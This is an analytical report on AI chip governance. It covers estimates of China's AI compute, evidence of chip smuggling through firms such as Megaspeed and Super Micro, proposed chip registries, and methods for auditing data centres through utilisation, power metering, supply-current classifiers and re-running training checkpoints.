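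The last step divides by 20 per cent, which multiplies the result by five. Corvino assumes that only this share of all the chips China has bought is operating at a given moment, while the rest are in transit, awaiting installation, idle between training runs or in reserve. The 20 per cent figure comes from conversations and other people's estimates, not measurement. At 30 per cent the answer would be 1.9 million, and at 10 per cent it would be 5.6 million.

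The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs. If 20 per cent is the share of chips operating at a given moment, Corvino should have divided only the number operating by 0.20. That number is 237,000 for inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over a year), or 271,000. The result is about 1.4 million, half the published figure. The published figure would be right if he meant the share of chips in service, whether busy or not, but he doesn't define it that way.

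The two totals also don't cover quite the same chips. Corvino describes his result as China's stock of chips, whereas Zakaria's 2.8 million H100e includes over a million that Chinese firms only rent abroad. Without the rented chips, Zakaria's total is 1.8 million.

ChinaTalk takes the match as a sign that it may be on the right track, though Corvino admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The account closes, because the residual is close to zero and well within the errors, but ranges this wide made that very likely. If both ranges are treated as 90 per cent intervals with normal errors, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 million H100e. The detection limit under the nuclear inspectors' formula would be almost 5 million, so the comparison might not reveal it if China had more than twice the computing power in either estimate. The agreement is some evidence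 that neither total is wrong by a factor of ten, and ChinaTalk claims little more.

### What a chip registry would add

The international registry proposed in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* would replace much of this inference with a count of chips. The University of Cambridge, some of whose researchers helped draft the proposal, says that a regularly audited registry would show precisely how much computing power each country and company has. Belfield, one of those researchers, argues that it makes sense to track advanced AI chips because they are rare and powerful, and governments already track many other economic transactions. The proposal also suggests giving each chip a unique identifier, which would let an auditor tell which chips are missing as well as how many.

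Registering chips at the factory would be relatively simple. According to Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI*, fewer than two dozen plants can make advanced AI chips, and a registry could build on the supply chain's existing practices. *OHGOOD* proposes a non-profit body to run such a registry, which would also record each chip's transfer and, unlike sales figures, its rental and destruction.

A registry that recorded only chips sold after it opened could soon cover most AI computing power, because the stock grows so quickly. By Epoch AI's figures, a registry opened at the start of 2024 would, by the end of 2025, have covered roughly nine-tenths of the computing power sold since 2022.

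Supporters acknowledge several problems, including a black market in "ghost chips." *What Role Can Compute Play in AI Governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, adds that badly designed controls could invade privacy or concentrate power, and recommends exempting small-scale AI computing. This exemption would spare ordinary users, but a patient buyer might be able to build a large cluster from exempt purchases.

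A registry also records where a chip is supposed to be, but the chip may be somewhere else. Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET examined five kinds of location check and concluded that only two, physical inspection and signal timing, are currently good enough. Signal timing measures how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and trusted servers, which limits how far away the chip can be. In their simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. But Tavenner quotes Feldgoise as saying that signal timing has serious limitations, and he recommends inspections as a follow-up. A chip that stops responding could be broken, unplugged or in another country, and it would take an inspection to find out which.

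## Have gaps in chip records revealed diverted hardware?

Gaps in chip records have strengthened several suspicions of smuggling, but no publicly known gap has proved a case by itself. The best-known gap, 50,000 Nvidia chips missing at a Singaporean company called Megaspeed, may since have closed. In most cases that led to charges or seizures, the published evidence came from other sources, such as messages, intercepted shipments and inspections.

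### Fifty thousand chips at Megaspeed

Megaspeed keeps Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres and rents them to customers such as the Chinese company Alibaba. American rules generally allow such rentals. Thairath reports that, according to customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia, Megaspeed imported about 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. The boundary of this mass balance is the company, so if Megaspeed had sold or re-exported nothing, its stock should have equalled its imports.

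In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* The account was therefore:

136,000 imported − 86,000 found = 50,000 missing

The gap is 37 per cent of the imports, far too large to be explained by miscounted servers, but timing could explain part of it. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300s in November 2025 alone, according to Malaysian trade records cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. If these arrived after the inspectors had left, they count as imports but could not have been in the stock they inspected, and the gap shrinks to about 32,500.

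Other chips may have been in storage. According to a photograph caption in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), US workers found Megaspeed's orders still in boxes at a technology park. In December 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed to have "counted every one".

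Finding the chips resolves the gap better than revising the import figures, just as recovering plutonium powder from the gloveboxes at Tokaimura was better than recalculating the balance. But Nvidia has not said how many chips the warehouses held. If "substantially" means 95 per cent of the total, 6,800 chips could still be missing, enough for a large cluster. Unless the inspectors recorded serial numbers or counted every site on the same day, somebody could also have moved chips from a data centre to a warehouse between visits and had them counted twice.

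The first count also has problems. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia told American officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but that two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. If those two are right, inspectors may have found fewer than 86,000 chips, or found them somewhere other than where Nvidia reported.

A single total can also hide a mismatch between models. More than half of the imported chips were Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of them at the data centres, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by Crypto News Navigator. If that was the same inspection, more than 60,000 Blackwells were missing. The inspectors would also have found about 80,000 older chips, although customs had recorded fewer than 68,000. Megaspeed may have obtained the extra chips through purchases or transfers that the customs data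 missed. This surplus would have made the overall gap smaller than the shortage of Blackwells.

Sources may not mean the same thing by the 50,000. Grunewald describes them as chips that Nvidia could not find. Stanciuc describes them as a shortfall in the count Nvidia gave officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through its hardware partners. Such a shortfall would be an error in the record of inflows and wouldn't show that any chip had left a warehouse. Both descriptions could be true, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg as reporting that Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 chips, which supports Grunewald's version.

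The dispute was still unresolved in early December 2026. Megaspeed denies smuggling. It told the Associated Press that its business is lawful and that outside lawyers are investigating the claims (*Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe*, 2026). *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the company has also announced an audit of its inventory. Because Megaspeed pays the auditors, their count would be more convincing if it included serial numbers that Nvidia could check against its own records.

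The account lacks a figure for exports. Malaysia's trade ministry is trying to establish whether any chips that entered the country later left and, if so, whether they left legally, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026). Lawful re-exports would explain a gap without any chip having gone to China.

Nvidia has been unable to give a firm figure for the number of chips it sold to Megaspeed. *Troubling and potentially telling* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Republicans on a House committee that questioned Huang for 11 hours wrote that he could not recall or did not know the number. Two days later, Huang testified before the Senate that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). He did not concede that Megaspeed was responsible.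 His written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) says, in the past tense, that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, and promises to keep investigating. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

### China's imports and Malaysia's exports

Auditors can calculate a balance from customs records without any company's cooperation. A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear twice, once among Malaysia's exports and once among China's imports. The boundary is the journey between the two customs posts, where nothing should be added or lost. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, leaving a residual of $3.2 billion.

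Economists call such pairs of figures mirror statistics, and the two figures often differ even when no one has broken the law. Exporters usually report the value of goods at the port of departure, while importers add freight and insurance. For servers, which are expensive for their weight, those charges should add a few per cent. Some shipments also leave in one year and arrive in the next. Neither effect comes close to explaining why one figure is six times the other.

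Differences in how the two countries record a route could explain much more. Customs officers normally record an import by the country where the goods were made, and an export by its last known destination. If a factory in Malaysia sells servers to a trader in Hong Kong, who sends them on to Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia, both correctly. The two countries may also classify the same equipment differently, for example if one calls a half-assembled machine a server and the other calls it computer parts. And many countries' export figures exclude goods that only pass through their territory.

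Smuggling would leave a gap in the same direction. Malaysia has required permits for exporting high-performance American AI chips since 2025, so an exporter without one has a reason to lie to Malaysian customs. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is not illegal in China, so the buyer there has less reason to lie. In October 2026, Malaysian officials at the country's main airport seized 30 AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If such a shipment had reached China and been declared honestly there, only the Chinese records would have shown servers.

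If each server cost about $400,000, as those 30 did, a $3.2 billion gap would amount to nearly 8,000 servers. This estimate assumes every server in the gap contained AI chips, but the records do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones.

In *Covert Compute*, a report for the American research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4 per cent of the gap. Kondi thinks the findings almost certainly understate the problem, because they include only chips that the documents mention explicitly. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the other 99.6 per cent was smuggled.

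An auditor could narrow the possible explanations by adding Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and comparing neighbouring product categories. The auditor could also check the two countries' figures from before October 2022, when the American controls began. If China's figure was already several times Malaysia's, the likely cause is bookkeeping. A gap that opened only after the controls would be harder to attribute to bookkeeping. Atmospheric chemists used the same kind of before-and-after comparison to deal with the uncertain lifetime of CFC-11.

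A surge in imports is even weaker evidence. Shipments of graphics chips to Malaysia reached $2.74 billion in April 2025 alone, up 3,400 per cent since 2023, according to Taiwanese data reported in Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. Malaysia was also building many data centres, and without a count of the chips in them, there is nothing to compare the imports with. American officials had already asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, its trade minister told the Financial Times in an interview that Fortune (2025) summarised.

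### A hundred megawatts in Thailand

In the Super Micro case, server deliveries could be checked against data-centre capacity. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a US server manufacturer, with smuggling AI servers to China. Grunewald cites reports that OBON, a company in Bangkok, received servers worth about $2.5 billion or more. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

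The 100-megawatt figure looks about right. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion would have bought roughly 80,000 chips. By Parshall's figures for H100 servers, each chip needs about 1 kilowatt, or 1.6 with cooling, so 80,000 would need between 80 and 130 megawatts. About half of the chips were probably newer models that use more power.

This comparison limits how many chips could be running in Thailand, since they cannot use more power than the country's data centres can supply, but it does not close a balance. The servers would need 100 megawatts of the few hundred available, so they could have run there if one little-known firm had taken over a large share of the country's capacity. They could also have stayed in boxes, using no electricity, as some of Megaspeed's did. The comparison makes it unlikely that all the servers were operating in Thailand, but it doesn't show where they were.

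The evidence that the servers went to China comes from the indictment. Prosecutors allege that the buyer, which they call Company-1, could neither store nor use so many servers, and that most went to China through brokers working with the defendants. But they explicitly trace only $510 million worth of servers to China, about a fifth of the total, all in April and May 2025. Epoch AI interprets other passages as implying that at least half of the chips reached China, and its model covers a range from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

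A power check is useful because the buyer doesn't control the figures. Somebody can invent a customer or forge a delivery note, but writing 100 megawatts into a contract doesn't add them to a national grid. A seller could also make this check before shipping, by asking where the servers will be plugged in. Grunewald observes that in most alleged smuggling cases a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for, and got them anyway. According to Tom's Hardware, reporters noticed a similar mismatch between Megaspeed's declared data-centre capacity and the hardware it had imported.

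### Diverted chips and resold chips

None of these cases shows how much smuggling there is in total. Epoch AI tries to estimate the total with something close to a mass balance. Every successfully smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain (diversion) and then reach a user in China (resale), so an estimate of the chips diverted should agree with an estimate of the chips resold.

Epoch AI estimates diversion from the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. It lowers that total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then divides by the share of smuggling it assumes authorities and reporters have detected.

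For resale, it multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import directly without going through a dealer. The results, for all smuggling through the end of 2025, are:

| Estimate | Median (H100e) | 90 per cent range (H100e) |
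|---|---|---|
| Diversion | about 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | about 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | about 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined median is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, even though Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion estimate. This is because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two distributions, and both have long upper tails that pull the average up. Averaging also narrows the range, but fully only if the errors in the two estimates are independent.

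They are not entirely independent. Five cases appear on both lists, and chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China in mid-2025 may be the same ones described in the Super Micro indictment. The agreement between the medians is also an easy test to pass because the ranges are so wide. An inspector using the nuclear threshold (a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm) would have treated the difference as significant only if one median had been nearly five times the other.

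Most of the uncertainty in the estimate of diverted chips comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that authorities and reporters have detected. Epoch AI's median is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. As a rough calculation, suppose that three-quarters of the alleged Super Micro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all the others reached China. That gives about 190,000 H100e, or 152,000 after deducting 20 per cent for allegations that may be wrong. The estimated total is then about 610,000 H100e at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 190,000 at 80 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent. Changing this one assumption therefore reproduces almost the whole published range.

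Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its assumed rate partly on its estimates of detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It reasonably argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. Still, a chip dealer may be easier or harder to catch than a tax evader, and the list of known cases can't show which.

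Epoch AI counts Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips as evidence, at about 111,000 H100e. This is nearly two-fifths of the total alleged diversion, and the Super Micro case makes up half. Epoch AI treats the Megaspeed allegation as doubtful and allows for the possibility that none of the chips reached China. But it then scales up whatever amount remains, so with 80 per cent accuracy and 25 per cent detection, every H100e on the list adds about three to the estimate.

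If Nvidia did find all the chips, Megaspeed should come off the list. That lowers the diversion total in the rough calculation by 29 per cent, and the same cut would lower Epoch AI's median from 530,000 to about 375,000. The resale estimate wouldn't change, so the combined median would fall less. If diversion has a weight of 60 per cent, for example, the combined median would drop to around 570,000, well within the published range. Epoch AI might also need to assume that press allegations are less accurate than it had thought, since one of the two largest would be wrong.

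Newer reporting could change the estimate in the other direction. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, more than all the chips on Epoch AI's list. The report relies on two people who know the executive, and it is unclear how many of the chips were also among Megaspeed's purchases. Singapore's authorities investigated the same executive and found insufficient evidence of a crime, the Associated Press reports.

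Earlier estimates were slightly lower. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, suggested that smuggling was still fairly small in scale but would grow. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers moved around 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled two routes. In one, shell companies re-export small batches bought from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy chips in bulk and send on only some of them. The second route would be harder to notice because an inspector visiting the company would find working servers.

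CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may also have advertised the same chips.

ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100e through 2025 and Epoch AI's 660,000 both build on CNAS's work, so they don't independently confirm it. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about the number of sellers and how much each one sells. Epoch AI counts 23 per cent more chips than ChinaTalk, but its total in H100e is 47 per cent higher because it also assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells.

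### What investigators noticed first

Investigators already suspected Megaspeed before Nvidia's audit found that 50,000 chips were missing. The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after officials watching for diverted chips noticed suspicious activity, according to Techkoll's *USA:s justitiedepartement leder brottsutredning mot Nvidiakunden Megaspeed* (2026), a Swedish summary of the South China Morning Post. The department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and federal agents visited Megaspeed in June, as reported in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Singapore had begun its own inquiry that February, partly into possibly false declarations about server purchases. Nvidia's audit came months later and helped by giving investigators a specific number to explain.

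In the Super Micro case, too, the power comparison alone would not have supported the charges, which rest on the alleged actions of the defendants and their brokers. It is less clear what first drew the authorities' attention. Epoch AI mentions that the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the allegations became public.

Smaller cases have relied mostly on evidence about particular people or shipments. In one that Fortune (2026) describes, a marketing executive in New York allegedly used WeChat to look for partners who could move Nvidia chips to China. In another, according to The Wire China, American agents intercepted a shipment in Atlanta, and the smugglers then allegedly switched to warehouses near New York, where workers relabelled the chips with a fake company's name. Malaysian officials found the 30 servers at the airport by inspecting the cargo. The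 developer Moonshot AI came under suspicion because Chinese financing documents indicated that it was renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, which Moonshot disputes.

The gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs figures is the clearest case of a discrepancy that anyone could have found without a tip-off. It is also the least specific, because a difference between two national totals does not identify an exporter, buyer or shipment. Kondi learned more by looking at individual shipments.

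This record is weak evidence of how well a thorough audit would work, because hardly anyone has tried one. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to check whether their customers in South-East Asia still had the servers they had bought. That is the right comparison, but a supplier that makes it once may learn only where the servers were that day. In another case, a broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. The order is on Epoch AI's list of diversions, which leaves out attempts known to have failed, so the inspection apparently didn't prevent the diversion.

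CNAS recommends that the US government require companies to report every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Regular reports would supply the outflow figures missing from the Megaspeed account, at least for owners who reported honestly. To catch those who did not, CNAS proposes paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. CNAS calculates that the SEC programme has helped to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion since 2011.

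## Can a data centre's capacity be matched to its declared work?

Auditors can currently match a data centre's capacity to its declared work only roughly. Even when they know how many chips it holds and how long the chips ran, they still have to convert the declared work into chip-hours, and a plausible error in that conversion is big enough to hide a large training run. Measuring each chip's electric current and re-running samples of the work could reduce the error substantially. Researchers have tested both, but mostly on single chips and small models.

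### Three methods of compute accounting

Baker and colleagues describe three methods for a known data centre, leaving undeclared sites to other checks.

The simplest method counts the hours in which chips were active and assumes that the declared work ran efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × model utilisation)

Another method estimates the number of operations from the chips' power use, then compares it with the number the declared work needed:

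hardware operations explained = declared model operations × (hardware utilisation ÷ model utilisation)

Model operations are those the calculation requires, each counted once. Hardware operations also include any that chips repeat during training. Training a typical language model takes about six model operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Roughly two of the six are for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform about eight operations instead of six, so the ratio in the formula is 4/3. Inference normally repeats nothing, so its ratio is 1.

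Suppose power readings suggest that the chips performed 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and the developer declares 10²⁵. The residual is 4 × 10²⁴ operations, but it falls to about a sixth of that, 7 × 10²³, if the auditor allows for a repeated forward pass.

The remaining method does not count operations at all. The auditor looks for a physical signature, such as a pattern of power use or network traffic, that matches work already verified:

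chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the expected signature

Chip-hours should be fairly easy to count. They are the industry's usual billing unit, and Baker and colleagues suggest measuring them with an electricity meter on each server's power supply, backed by seals and cameras.

### Utilisation decides the residual

Suppose 10,000 chips run for 1,000 hours, which makes 10 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the operator declares one training run of 10²⁵ operations. How much of the time that run explains depends on the utilisation the auditor assumes:

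| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.3 million | 0.7 million |
| 40% | 6.9 million | 3.1 million |
| 50% | 5.6 million | 4.4 million |

Every row uses the same number of chips, hours and declaration, yet the largest residual is six times the smallest. Near 40 per cent, an error of one percentage point changes the residual by about 170,000 chip-hours.

If the auditor assumes 30 per cent utilisation and the developer actually reaches 50, the auditor credits the run with 3.7 million chip-hours it did not use, which could conceal undeclared work. That is more than DeepSeek reported for the whole of its V3 model. If the auditor assumes 50 per cent and an honest developer reaches 40, 1.4 million chip-hours look suspicious.

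Baker and colleagues would set the assumed utilisation high, so that a developer cannot gain spare chip-hours by being more efficient than the auditor expected. The auditor could start from the utilisation that similar work has achieved on similar machines, or calculate what the hardware should achieve. Training commonly reaches around 50 per cent. But small differences remain hard to predict. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. In the example, that would be 70,000 to 140,000 chip-hours.

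### Why an honest operator may not balance

An honest operator can have a residual for reasons other than inefficient code. Chips sit idle while they wait for data, repairs or other chips to finish. If a fault stops the whole cluster for a day, 240,000 chip-hours produce nothing. A training run that fails after two weeks has used two weeks of chip-hours but leaves no finished model to declare.

Experiments may matter more than any of these. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of it went to the final training runs of released models. The estimate covers one company and is based on spending rather than chip-hours. If the proportion is roughly typical, an account that lists only finished models would leave most of a research cluster's time unexplained.

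The operator can also declare failed runs and experiments, and an auditor can check them like any other work. The auditor can account for idle time too, if the meters show that a chip was inactive. Research clusters are harder to audit because they may run many small jobs with unfamiliar code, and each job needs its own estimate of utilisation.

To reduce false alarms, Baker and colleagues would use the best utilisation that developers can achieve in practice instead of a large overestimate. They also suggest that the auditor's side could help an inefficient operator improve its code. They admit this would transfer technology to a possible rival, but point out that the gain is limited because a developer already at 50 per cent can at most double its efficiency. For the power method, the parties could agree in advance on how many repeated operations to allow. Forbidding repetition altogether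 would simplify the arithmetic but make training considerably more expensive.

### What developers have to declare

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to estimate training compute, because extra duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two ways to make the estimate. The hardware-based formula is the usual conversion, which multiplies the chips' running time by their peak rate and utilisation. The other formula starts from the model's design. For many large language models it is:

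operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The guidelines estimate one model's training compute from its 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² operations. For another model, they multiply 370,000 H100-hours by the chip's peak rate and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, which gives 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

An auditor should be wary of a declaration based on the hardware formula. Suppose the operator of the 10,000 chips multiplies all 10 million chip-hours by the peak rate and a guessed utilisation of 28 per cent, and declares the result, about 10²⁵ operations. If the auditor divides that number by the same peak rate and utilisation, the auditor gets 10 million chip-hours again and the residual is zero, whatever the chips were doing. This is the same mistake as calculating groundwater by subtraction and then claiming that the water budget closes.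 The formula based on parameters and tokens avoids this mistake, provided that somebody verifies both the parameter count and the token count.

The European Commission also allows an error of 30 per cent either way. At 40 per cent utilisation, a report of 10²⁵ operations could represent from 4.9 million to 9.0 million chip-hours. Developers must count every operation equally, regardless of number format, but an A100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. An auditor who does not know the format could therefore be wrong about the time by a factor of two.

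The total need not include evaluations, failed experiments in generating data, exploratory research, the training of auxiliary models or the recalculation of intermediate results. Developers do have to count the computing used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts.

These rules suit their purpose of judging how capable a model might be, because a failed experiment doesn't make the released model stronger. But an auditor accounting for a data centre's computing needs to include the hours that experiment used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the need for standard methods of estimating training compute. A standard for auditors would need a second total covering all the work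 the chips did.

### How far power can limit hidden work

In the power method, the auditor multiplies the chips' power by the number of operations they perform per joule and adds up the result over time. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's measurements on the A100 showed that the number of operations per joule varies greatly. They also calculated what this uncertainty would allow an operator to hide.

An auditor has to accept any meter reading that honest work could have produced. If the declared work in fact used less energy than the auditor must allow for, the difference could have powered something else. The energy limit is:

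hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

Hidden work also needs time on the chip, so it has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The true limit on hidden work is the smaller of the two limits.

Kimpson and colleagues express the result as a share of what the chip could do at its peak rate in the declared number format. They assume the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and that the auditor has confirmed this. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 1.16 times that capacity. The share can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use the faster 8-bit format.

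The worst case occurs when the declared work takes up 42 per cent of capacity. Above that, free time limits undeclared work more tightly than power does, so a power meter adds nothing to the limit already set by the chip's published speed. Well-run training often operates at around 42 per cent, so a power meter alone would add little to many audits.

The figure of 1.16 combines several worst cases that may not be able to occur together. To test how much work could be hidden in practice, the researchers ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one with only the declared work and one with undeclared work added. The most they hid was still a large share of the chip's capacity, at 0.41.

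More information lowers the calculated limit, as each row of this table adds a condition to those above it:

| What the auditor knows | Largest hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Power use and declared number format | 1.16 |
| Energy needed for the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as the 8-bit language-model calculations tested | 0.071 |
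| The chip's idle power is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

Re-running the work helps most, but only if the auditor knows what clock speed the operator's chips ran at. Without it, the limit stays at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of checking the clock speed is ready for use. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the auditor's chips use nearly the same energy as the operator's. The energy use of four A100s matched to within 2 to 3 per cent, but the researchers did not compare different chip models.

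Their measurements came from the energy counter built into the chip. An external meter, which also registers overheads, would give looser limits.

### Recognising work from its current

A power meter may be better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing than how much. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clipped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran seventeen language models and twenty-five programs unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training from all other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The most recognisable part of training was the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's weights.

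The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after preparing it with examples of the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training for three of the disguises, but did worse on the fourth.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chip's own sensors and reached a similar accuracy, 98 per cent across nine types of chip. Their detection rate fell to 43 per cent against one method of disguising the training. An operator can also falsify on-chip readings more easily than those from an external sensor.

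A classifier may fail against a disguise that nobody anticipated. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests the opposite approach, in which the auditor records the chip's supply current during its declared work and treats any other pattern as undeclared. This is closer to what an accountant needs, and the detector requires no examples of training workloads.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and gave the detector examples of only inference and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows containing training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 short bursts of training that interrupted declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

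The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate is very uncertain, because less than half an hour of that time was inference and the rest was idling. An auditor could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should trigger alarms on many chips at once. However, Kimpson did not test groups of chips.

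The method also depends on the quality of the original recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. That failure is obvious, but an operator who corrupts the recordings can cause a worse one, in which the monitor misses training and raises no alarm. Auditors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be undeclared. They would also need recordings from several days, because a simpler version of the detector that relied on a single session flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days.

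An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. In Kimpson's test, undeclared programs unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. This is acceptable for compute accounting, because those hours belong in the residual until somebody explains them. But a matching signature doesn't fully explain an hour either, because, as Baker and colleagues warn, an operator might imitate the expected signature while doing less of the declared work. They recommend testing how feasible this is.

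The model in Kimpson's experiment had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models, and the chip had only three kinds of declared work. A commercial data centre would have far more kinds, and the recordings would have to include them all.

Monitoring a whole building would need fewer sensors. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this and wrote a program that follows the rhythm as it drifts. With a meter taking two readings a second, the program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

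Only one of eight disguises worked, and in its strongest form it hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the program still detected at least 87 per cent of those runs. In small experiments, the disguise also meant that the developer needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get an equally good model. The results are encouraging, but they come from a simulated data centre, which may be more orderly than a real one.

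### Re-running a sample

All three accounting methods give credit for declared work, so the auditor has to know that the work took place. To check this, Baker and colleagues propose repeating small parts of it. During training, developers periodically save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training from the earlier one and checks whether the result matches the later one. For inference, the auditor re-runs a random selection of users' prompts.

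Re-running also lets the auditor count the operations directly instead of accepting the developer's total. A re-run on similar chips would show roughly what utilisation the code can reach, and this measurement would replace the weakest number in the chip-hour formula.

A match isn't complete proof, because a dishonest developer might construct records that reproduce correctly without having done the declared training. Baker and colleagues would make this harder by requiring random starting weights and a random order of training data, and by testing each checkpoint for memorisation of the data it has most recently seen. Researchers have done only limited experiments with these defences. A developer could also overstate how much computing the work needed. The auditor could look for duplicate jobs and for code that performs pointless calculations, though Baker and colleagues expect such code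 to be difficult to detect.

Honest work may also fail to match exactly. Computers round the results of most AI arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that operators can solve this by recording details such as the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests processed together. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding exactly for a 4-billion-parameter model, but the software is still a slow prototype.

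The auditor doesn't need to repeat very much. If a fraction p of the records is false and the auditor checks n of them at random, then:

chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

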